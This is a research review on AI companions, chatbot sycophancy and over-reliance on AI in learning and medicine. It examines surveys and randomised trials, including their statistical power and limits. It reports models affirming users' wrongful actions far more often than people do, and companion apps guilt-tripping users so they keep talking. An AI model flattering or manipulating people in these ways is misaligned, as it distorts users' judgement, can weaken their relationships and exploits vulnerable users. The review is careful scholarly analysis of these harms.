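Gallup worked with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital to run an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't.

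Most of these companion users had at least one strong friendship in person, as did about 93% of all respondents. Even if the other 7% were all among the 33% who used AI companions, that would leave at least 26% of respondents, or nearly four in five companion users, with such a friendship. This doesn't rule out loneliness, since a teenager can have a close friend and still feel alone.

Experiences and use also differed by country. Almost half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Almost 40% of young people in Brazil used AI every day, compared with 20% in the United States, Britain and Canada. Results from American users may therefore not apply elsewhere, and differences between countries could reflect how people answer surveys as well as how they use AI.

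Common Sense Media found a similar link among American children who use AI, with daily users more likely to feel lonely. The link appears in different countries and age groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but these studies don't show what causes it.

### Cause and effect

Loneliness could lead people to use AI companions, or the companions could make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Something else could cause both. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

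The third possibility can produce a sizeable gap even when AI has no effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are socially isolated. Of those, 60% are lonely and 60% use an AI companion. Among the other 800, 20% are lonely and 25% use one. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely.

| | Use a companion | Don't use one |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated people | 120, of whom 72 are lonely | 80, of whom 48 are lonely |
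| Everyone else | 200, of whom 40 are lonely | 600, of whom 120 are lonely |
| Total | 320, of whom 112 are lonely (35%) | 680, of whom 168 are lonely (25%) |

About a third of these people use a companion, as in Gallup's survey, and the users are 10 points lonelier even though the companions had no effect on their loneliness. Gallup's results suggest that one source of isolation is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. Young people without one were much more likely to lack friendships of every kind the survey covered, even after the researchers accounted for country, gender, age, how urban the area was and how well they got on with their parents.

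Comparing people who are equally isolated would remove the false gap in this example, but it could also hide real harm. If talking to a chatbot every evening leads a student to drop his friends, and losing them makes him lonely, comparing him with other isolated students would hide the chatbot's effect, because his isolation is part of the harm. To avoid this, researchers need to measure isolation before people start using a companion and then follow them over time.

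Following people over time helps only if researchers know what else is happening in their lives. Phang and colleagues could see some power users becoming more emotional in their conversations, but couldn't tell whether the cause was ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement. Some evidence suggests that isolation comes first. In the trial run alongside their study, people with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, but the correlation was only −0.09, so prior social contact explained less than 1% of the variation in use.

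### Demographic traits or individual circumstances

The 2026 study of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, appears to show that individual traits predict dependence better than demographic ones. Of the 290 participants, all Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, 74 said they felt dependent on them. These 74 did not differ significantly from the rest in gender, ethnicity, education or age. They used chatbots more often, typically several times a day instead of several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. They also disagreed less strongly that they used chatbots to manage their feelings, and were more likely to say that a chatbot's validation made them use it more.

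The study found no demographic differences, which is weak evidence that none exist. It had 43 Black participants, so the share of them who felt dependent would have had to differ from everyone else's by about 14 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. It did not report income. Its participants were all of similar age and came from a paid research website and a newsletter for interns.

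The study also doesn't show that personal circumstances matter more, because it didn't measure loneliness, distress or attachment style (how a person usually seeks and handles closeness). The traits that predicted dependence all concerned how people use AI. They are nearly the same thing as dependence, since someone who needs a chatbot to calm down will naturally also report using one to manage her feelings.

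On average, participants who called themselves dependent disagreed with the items on standard dependence scales, and only five used chatbots for anything like companionship. Many were describing over-reliance on AI for schoolwork, code or everyday decisions. One said they had "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class. So the study can't establish what predicts emotional dependence.

Sharma and colleagues found a stronger link with personal circumstances. The more vulnerable or attached to Claude a user appeared, the more likely the conversation was to have the potential to weaken their judgement and to show signs of having done so. But the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the assistant's behaviour from the same text. A frightened message about being followed could raise both ratings, so the method itself may produce part of the link.

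Surveys that measured both demographic traits and personal circumstances found conflicting results. Neither race nor loneliness predicted problematic use in the follow-up by Suh and colleagues. Ueda and colleagues found that heavy use of AI for mental health was more common among Black respondents, but not among people with no one to confide in. But in Common Sense Media's survey, lonely children were much more likely than others to choose a chatbot first when they wanted to talk about their feelings.

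Part of the conflict may come from studies measuring different outcomes. Ethnicity fairly consistently predicts how much people use AI for emotional support, but there is little evidence that it predicts dependence among people who use AI equally. The evidence that loneliness predicts dependence is better but also mixed. The most reliable predictor so far is using AI to manage feelings, which is partly a symptom of dependence.

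Larger surveys alone are unlikely to resolve this for the most attached users. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, a random sample of 20,000 would include about 30 such users. Researchers would need to sample about 513,000 people to include 100 such users from an ethnic group that makes up 13% of users (100 ÷ 0.0015 ÷ 0.13). Even the 130,000 users whose education OpenAI matched would include only about 25 from such a group, too few for the outside company to release a figure. AI companies have enough users for the comparison, but they would need to add data on income and ethnicity, which their records lack.

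## Randomised experiments on flattery and emotional dependence

In randomised experiments, a single conversation with a flattering assistant leaves people more convinced that they are right and less willing to apologise than a conversation with a critical one. Researchers have not found that flattery affects any ethnic group, age group or sex more than others, but their samples could reveal only very large differences, and they have barely studied whether the effect varies with income. Trials lasting several weeks have found small effects on how people see their relationships and little evidence that a chatbot's design makes people emotionally dependent.

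### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *Science* in March 2026. They first used three collections of text to measure how often 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorse what a user has done. One collection came from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault.

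| What users wrote | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Forum posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The human rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. Readers thought he should have taken the bags home, but GPT-4o called his intention to clean up "commendable".

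The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points. For advice requests, the average endorsement rate calculated from the counts in the October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues is 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

These rates cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, and most answers did neither. For the advice requests, the researchers excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's answers as neutral or only implicitly approving. GPT-5 clearly endorsed or rejected only 8% of the harmful acts, and it endorsed 57% of those. When the researchers counted every answer to the advice requests, nine of the 11 models still explicitly endorsed users more often than people did, though by smaller margins.

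Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that strangers' comments may not resemble real social life, because people flatter each other too. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. In the reply, Cheng and her co-authors accepted that no single human baseline is ideal, since people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown whether friends would side with the user as often as models do.

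The answer to that question also affects who is harmed more. Someone whose sister would have told her she was being unfair loses more by asking a chatbot that flatters her than someone whose friends would have flattered her too.

### What one conversation does

The three experiments involved 2,405 American adults, and the researchers registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict adapted from the forum. In one conflict, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Still in that role, they then wrote a message to the other person and answered questions. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The other varied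 whether the researchers told participants that a person or an AI had written the reply, but an AI wrote all of them.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after flattery than after criticism. Most ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, and the two trust scales ran from 0 to 7.

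| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
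| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, flattery raised participants' sense of being right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair by about 10%. The measure of willingness to repair combined three questions about whether participants should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

A warm tone made no difference to either of these ratings. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made no difference either, although they trusted the reply less when they believed this. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to protect people from flattery.

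The comparison assistant was critical, not neutral, so the experiments can't separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism. A chatbot that tells people they behaved badly may well make them less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and say that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare flattery with neutral replies. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with an assistant. Those who got the flattering version were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else isn't quite the opposite of accepting blame, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest the effect of flattery alone could be smaller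 than the table implies.

The closest measure of behaviour is the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone.

The paper's title also says that sycophancy "promotes dependence". The experiments measured trust and the intention to come back after one conversation, which is weaker than emotional dependence because people also intend to return to a service when they are simply happy with it.

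### Did flattery affect some people more?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, partly because flattery's effects hardly changed when they controlled for participants' traits. But in a randomised experiment, controlling for traits would hardly change the average effect even if flattery affected some groups more than others. Suppose flattery raised Black participants' sense of being right by two points and everyone else's by one, and 15% of participants were Black. Both conditions would contain about the same share of Black participants, so the average effect would be about 1.15 points with or without race in the analysis. To find the difference, researchers have to compare the effect in one group with the effect in another, which is called testing for an interaction.

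They did run these tests. The appendix to the Cheng and colleagues preprint, which covers the tone experiment and the live chat, lists 12 interactions with a p-value below 0.05. The corrected values in the same table imply that the researchers tested about 22 traits for each of six ratings in the tone experiment, and 21 in the live chat. That is 258 tests:

(6 × 22) + (6 × 21) = 258

If no trait made any difference, about 13 of these (5%) would still fall below 0.05 by chance, so twelve is roughly what noise would produce.

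Only one interaction remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the tone experiment, flattery did more to convince people they were right when they had a more positive attitude to AI, and its effect grew by 0.31 points for each extra point on the attitude scale. This interaction was not significant in the live chat (p = 0.08).

Still, attitude to AI is the most promising of these traits. In both experiments, the more people liked AI, the more flattery reduced their willingness to repair. The reduction grew by 0.21 points per point of attitude in one experiment and 0.20 in the other. Neither result alone was statistically significant after correction, but combining them gives an effect of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.055, which is 3.7 standard errors from zero. Combining results after seeing that they match exaggerates the evidence, so this needs testing again with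 new participants.

Four of the 12 interactions involved demographic traits, and none involved race. In the tone experiment, flattery raised trust in the adviser's integrity and the wish to return, but both effects were smaller among older people, by about a quarter of a point per decade of age. The live chat showed no similar pattern for age, but it suggested that flattery increased men's wish to return less than women's. The fourth interaction concerned nonbinary participants, of whom there were only ten.

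The published version reports similar results. Attitude to AI remains significant in the tone experiment, and the main text reports no demographic moderator. It adds that, in the experiment on stated authorship, flattery had more effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. But participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because it had already persuaded them.

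Knowledge of a subject may offer some protection against biased information and flattery. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes an experiment in which people read search results about ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates. The researchers varied which side the information favoured and whether the tone was flattering. Biased information changed opinions a good deal and flattery changed them a little, but both had less effect on people who already knew about the system. Trust in AI made people less susceptible to the biased information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that liking AI makes people easier to influence.

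These experiments can't show whether flattery affects poorer people more, because they include no data on income. According to the preprint, the questionnaire covered age, gender, race, personality and experience of AI. The preprint doesn't mention income or education, and its breakdown by race has no separate figure for Hispanic participants.

### How large a difference the experiments could detect

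Even for the traits that the researchers recorded, a null result means less than it seems to, because minority groups are small. Take an experiment with N people, half of them in each condition, and measure the effects in standard deviations of the rating. The standard error of the average effect is 2/√N, or 0.07 for 800 people. For a group that makes up a share p of the sample, the standard error of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is

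2 ÷ √(N × p × (1 − p))

For a group that is 12% of the sample, this comes to 0.22, about three times the standard error of the main effect. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.61 standard deviations, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies the formula to 800 people, using the shares of Black and Asian participants in the live chat.

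| Group | Share of sample | Standard error, as a multiple of the main effect's | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the sample, such as one sex | 50% | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Black participants | 15% | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| A group of 12% | 12% | 3.1 | 0.61 |
| Asian participants | 7% | 4.0 | 0.80 |

These are very large differences for this kind of experiment. Judging by the confidence intervals for the live chat, flattery's overall effect was about 0.63 standard deviations on people's sense of being right and 0.26 on their willingness to repair. If the effect on willingness to repair had been 0.26 standard deviations larger for Black participants than for everyone else, or roughly double, the live chat would have had about a one in four chance of detecting the difference. Correcting for 21 tests would have cut that chance to about one in 25.

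The experiments make it unlikely that flattery strongly convinces members of one large ethnic group that they are right while leaving everyone else unmoved. But one group could still be 50% more susceptible than another, or even twice as susceptible when it comes to apologising. Pooling all 2,405 participants would reduce the smallest detectable difference for a group making up 12% of participants to about 0.35.

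A better solution is to recruit a larger share of participants from the groups of interest. Detecting that extra 0.26 would take about 4,400 people if the group made up 12% of the sample, but only about 1,900 if it made up half.

In the live chat, Black participants rated their likelihood of returning 0.32 points higher than White participants with similar attitudes to AI, averaged over both versions of the assistant. They also trusted the assistant more. Wanting to return affects exposure more than susceptibility. The difference in likelihood of returning may be chance, because there was no such difference in the tone experiment and the figure isn't corrected for the many comparisons in the same analysis. But it fits the surveys in which Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to use chatbots for emotional support.

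### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults to test whether the effects of flattery build up, which a single conversation can't show. They gave participants a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it, on topics chosen because uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

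By the end, people with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than for people with the neutral assistant, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. People with the flattering assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people.

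The preference for AI advice was one of four main outcomes in the trial. The other three did not differ significantly between the flattering and neutral assistants: how understood people felt by others, how intellectually humble they were, and how favourably they rated themselves against the average person. In the experiments in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, however, flattering conversations about politics did inflate people's self-ratings, and also made their views more extreme. Arguing about politics and discussing whether to quit a job may inflate people's opinion of themselves to different degrees.

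The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered it as an exploratory measure, so it needs confirming. A separate experiment with 592 people offers a plausible explanation. Those who had just talked to the flattering assistant expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about their problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations).

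Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether people would choose flattery. They had 500 adults chat briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective.

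The main paper doesn't break these choices down by age, ethnicity or income, so it doesn't show which groups prefer flattery. A breakdown would be imprecise anyway, because with 60 people in a minority group, the margin of error on the difference between that group and everyone else would be about 13 points.

The researchers found no sign that flattery over the three weeks had more effect on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable people or those who already trusted AI's advice. This is weak evidence against the idea that isolation makes people more susceptible. The flattering and neutral groups probably had about 680 people in total, so a comparison of the less connected half with the better connected half could reliably detect a difference in flattery's effect only if it was at least about 0.43 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect. An analysis using the full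 range of people's social ties would be somewhat more sensitive but would still miss moderate differences.

### Companionship and dependence

The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured emotional dependence more directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day and measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

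The first version of the paper described some differences between the groups, but the revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. Across all the groups, however, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes these associations as small.

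The randomised trial did not assign people to different amounts of ChatGPT use, so the link it found between time spent and loneliness is only observational evidence that heavy use is harmful.

Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but the trial also had no group without a chatbot, so there is no way to know whether ChatGPT contributed to the change.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by encouraging randomly chosen people to change how much they use a chatbot. For example, they could pay a random half of a group of heavy users to cut down for a month. If the paid half used it 20 minutes a day less than the other half and became 0.1 standard deviations less lonely by comparison, each daily minute would account for about 0.005 standard deviations. That calculation would be valid only if the payment affected loneliness solely by reducing use.

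Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or considered it more socially attractive, tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't show that the assigned conditions affected those people differently. The trial was also poorly suited to finding demographic differences in the conditions' effects, because each of the nine groups had only about 109 people. An ethnic minority making up 12% of the sample would have had about 13 members in each group.

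Guingrich and Graziano did include a comparison without a chatbot, assigning 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, twice as large as those in the three-week trial of flattery.

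People who wanted more social connection tended to see the companion as more human. People who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on their relationships with family and friends. Lonelier people did not see it as more human, which is surprising if loneliness makes people vulnerable to companions. But the researchers did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so these links may not be causal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

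Commercial companion apps may be harder to stop using than the chatbots in these trials. The same review describes a study of six popular apps, five of which used emotional pressure when people tried to say goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. In a general sample of adults, this pressure kept people talking longer. This is evidence that design can prolong use, but prolonging one conversation falls far short of creating dependence.

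Other recent trials have also found little effect on how people feel overall. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between people with the flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and they cite several trials of similar length with consistent results. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no happier for it.

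### Who is missing from the experiments

Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The three-week trial's sample matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the participants were still volunteers comfortable online. They are unlikely to include someone like a retired farmer who has just discovered ChatGPT, and nobody knows whether such people are easier or harder to flatter.

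None of these experiments included children. The surveys of teenagers found large differences by ethnicity and income in the use of AI for schoolwork and emotional support, but there is no experimental evidence on whether the same flattery affects a 14-year-old more than a 38-year-old, the average age in the *Science* paper. The weak evidence that flattery builds less trust among older adults can't be extended to teenagers.

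People in crisis are missing too, mostly by design. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, to avoid distressing anyone. They turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits, mainly people who couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of their examples. They also instructed the assistant to offer to skip sensitive topics. These precautions were sensible, but they mean we can learn little from the experiment about someone who asks a chatbot whether her family would be better off without her.

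The people who rely on assistants most are also poorly represented. Participants were asked to have 12 conversations in three weeks, far fewer than someone who has several a day. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the assistant's memory after each conversation, and an assistant that remembers a year of someone's arguments with her husband might flatter her more convincingly. About 16% of participants with an assistant did not complete all 12 conversations, despite a bonus for finishing.

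No ethics committee would allow researchers to assign suicidal people to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. But researchers could recruit vulnerable people who already confide in an assistant, give half of them a less flattering version, and see whether that half does better.

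## Experiments on over-reliance in learning and medical decisions

In randomised trials of AI tutors, students with weaker skills have gained either less than stronger students or about as much, and little good evidence shows that tutors harm them more. One trial found that a chatbot that gave out answers lowered exam scores, but that result is an average across all students, so it doesn't show whether weaker students were harmed more. In the best-known medical trial, members of the public made no better decisions with an assistant than without one.

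### Two ways a gap can widen

An AI assistant can widen the gap between strong and weak students without harming anyone. Suppose strong students start one standard deviation ahead in maths. If an AI tutor raises their scores by 0.4 standard deviations and weak students' scores by 0.1, the gap grows to 1.3. If a chatbot lowers strong students' scores by 0.1 and weak students' by 0.4, the gap also grows to 1.3, but both groups do worse. Removing the assistant would help weak students in the chatbot case and hurt them in the tutor case, so a school can't decide whether to remove it just from knowing that the gap widened.

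To measure over-reliance on learning tools, researchers also have to test people after taking the assistant away. Help often narrows gaps between people while they have it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave human tutors live suggestions from a language model. The tutors' students mastered more topics, and the gains were largest for the least experienced tutors. This result doesn't show whether those tutors would teach better or worse once the suggestions stopped.

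### Chatbots that give answers

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran this kind of test with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One group practised maths with only their usual course materials. A second could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4 for anything, including the answer. A third used a version that gave hints designed with teachers' help. All the students then took an exam without AI.

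During practice, the unguarded chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. In the exam, students who had used the unguarded chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the hint version largely avoided this loss. Practice scores alone would therefore have misled students about how well the unguarded chatbot was working.

Even if every student who relied on a chatbot lost the same amount, some groups could lose more on average than others. American teenagers from the poorest homes are nearly three times as likely as those from better-off homes to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. If both groups use it as the Turkish students used the unguarded version, the average loss would be nearly three times as large among the poorest teenagers.

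Restricting a chatbot doesn't always help, though. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some also had an AI tutor throughout, and others could use the tutor only after reading first. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. Students rewarded for good results may have more reason to ask for explanations than teenagers working through a problem sheet.

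A much larger university trial, with 7,200 students, also found gains. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, had instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly chose which classes would get them immediately and which at least a term later. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers analysed class averages and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges that reach almost to zero.

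Bastani also co-authored this trial, and the two results are fairly easy to reconcile. The Turkish chatbot let students skip the thinking that practice is meant to involve, whereas most of the university instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. However, Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which designs worked best. Their main results are also averages, so they don't show whether struggling students shared in the gains. One instructor said some people used the AI a lot "while the rest used it once".

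### Students who start ahead

The best evidence that stronger students gain more comes from Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over, in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that coaches students with questions. Teachers planned the lessons, and students shared a device in pairs for about 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. The other classes had normal lessons.

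On average, the tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. But the gain was larger for students who started with more skill. The trial's regression gives

gain = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting maths skill

with skill measured in standard deviations from the average. A student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The gap between them therefore grew by 0.39 in about two months. This looks like unequal benefit, but the figure for the weaker student is uncertain. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the true effect on him could be anything from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.30.

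One result does suggest harm. Scores fell by 0.08 in grade 7, a statistically significant drop, though they rose by about 0.35 in grade 8. The grade 7 result deserves little weight on its own because it comes from only 16 classes, and standard errors based on so few tend to be too small. Grade 7 students have also had a year less maths, so the difference between grades and the difference by starting skill may partly be the same effect.

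Google & Fab AI suspect that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills hold weaker students back, but their data don't support the reading explanation. Students who did poorly on an English reading test before the trial gained about as much as those who did well. Working in pairs may have helped weak readers, since they could rely on a partner.

Over-reliance probably doesn't explain the gap either. Students were looking for a ready answer in 25% of the conversations (weighted by length) in the first week, but in 1% by late November. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. Another Gemini model made these classifications, and because students shared devices, the researchers couldn't link conversations to individual scores. The weaker student in each pair may have mostly watched.

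*One Click Away* is the more useful trial for comparing rich and poor students, because about two-thirds of its students were eligible for free or reduced-price school meals. Over two years, Oreopoulos and Low studied students in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives guiding questions instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

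The programme raised scores by 0.04 standard deviations a term, or 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year. The table shows how the effect differed between groups in the two trials. A negative number means the group gained less than its comparison group.

| Trial | Group | Difference in effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (average effect 0.26) | Each standard deviation weaker in maths | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.07 |
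| | Each standard deviation weaker in reading | +0.03 | −0.09 to +0.15 |
| | Girls | +0.08 | −0.10 to +0.27 |
| Tennessee (average effect 0.04 a term) | Each standard deviation weaker in maths | −0.01 | −0.09 to +0.07 |
| | Eligible for free or reduced-price meals | +0.01 | −0.03 to +0.04 |
| | Black students | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 |
| | Hispanic students | 0.00 | −0.05 to +0.04 |

The Tennessee differences are close to zero, and the ranges are narrow for these experiments. But the programme's whole effect was only 0.04, so poorer students could have gained almost nothing or about twice as much as the others. The trial rules out a large absolute difference by income, which none of the flattery experiments could do. It provides little evidence about strong students, since they weren't in remedial sessions.

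It is also a weak test of AI because, although nearly every student tried Khanmigo, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one in seven messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while others were replies like "idk". The gains per hour of practice were similar to other researchers' estimates for Khan Academy without the tutor. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student who wants to use it well, but that most students don't use it that way.

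This suggests a common way for AI tutors to benefit students unequally. If a tutor helps only students who ask good questions, it will help those who already know what they don't understand. Making the tutor easier to reach may not fix this. In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but students messaged it no more than before.

A separate experiment in the same school district better isolates the effect of AI. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practise maths with or without AI help in otherwise similar software. Some had to master each exercise before moving on. Students with both AI help and this requirement had the most encouraging results on a test a week later, but the gains were only marginally significant. Making students deal with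 their mistakes may especially benefit those who wouldn't have asked for help.

### Larger losses among first-generation students

Only one of these trials reported bigger losses in a disadvantaged group. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 University of Maryland instructors would offer their students a study assistant built on GPT-4o. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was only marginally significant. The loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university as for other students.

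Taken at face value, this is unequal harm. It is very hard to blame the assistant, however. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen points out that only about 15% of the students who were offered it ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole loss across all courses came from those users, the average loss for each of them would be

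0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That would take a typical student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, in many cases after a single session. Some other explanation seems more likely. With only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift the result a lot. Offering an official assistant might also have encouraged students to use ordinary chatbots, or changed how instructors taught. Liu and colleagues say their results must be interpreted in light of wider AI use at the university.

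Students' participation in online coursework, including discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, even more than their grades. If the fall is real, it could explain the lower grades without any student accepting a wrong answer from the chatbot, because students lose marks for quizzes they miss.

The pattern of use is perhaps more informative than the effect on grades. Students with the lowest high-school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, though not all the differences were significant. Hispanic students were more likely to use it than White students. About 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer, so most students had something closer to the Turkish school's unguarded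 chatbot. If that kind of help does reduce learning, weaker students at Maryland were more exposed to the harm.

### Medical decisions

In medicine, an assistant that can produce the right answer may still fail to convey it to the person asking. In an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use.

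| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at choosing what to do than people who used their usual sources, and they were worse at naming medical conditions. The transcripts suggest that participants often left out important symptoms and that, when the model mentioned the right condition, they often didn't include it in their answer.

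A made-up example shows how easily this happens. Suppose a user gives enough detail 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and the user picks it out from the model's other suggestions 60% of the time. The chance of a right answer is

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 34%

If a user who knows less about health manages each of her steps only 50% of the time, her chance falls to 24%, even with the same model. An assistant could therefore benefit educated people more without treating anyone differently. The trial's overall results don't show whether this happened.

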